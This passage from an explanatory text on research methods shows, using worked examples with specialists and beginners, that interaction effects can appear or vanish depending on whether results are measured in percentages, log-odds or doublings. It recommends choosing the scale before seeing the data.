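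The specialists now seem to lose almost three times as much. Their error rate also triples, from 5% to 15%, while the beginners' rises by only a third. All these descriptions are correct, so a researcher who analysed percentages could report that time pressure affects everyone equally, while another who fitted a logistic model to the same data could report that knowledge makes people more vulnerable to it.

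The chess example has the same problem. If a second task takes up two of an evaluator's five chunks, the lawyer's limit falls from 20 steps to 12 and the beginner's from five to three. The lawyer loses four times as many steps, but both lose 40% of their limit, or 0.74 doublings. If memory and knowledge multiply in this way, their effects add up when limits are measured in doublings, and the interaction disappears.

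Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data. They can measure failure thresholds in doublings of expert checking time, as in the earlier examples. They can report accuracy in both percentage points and log-odds, and treat an interaction that appears on only one scale as unresolved.

Some differences between effects remain on any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower accuracy. If extra time raises beginners' accuracy from 60% to 75% and leaves specialists at 85%, the two effects are unequal on every such scale. The same is true if a reference sheet improves accuracy in law but not in medicine, while extra time improves it in medicine but not in law.
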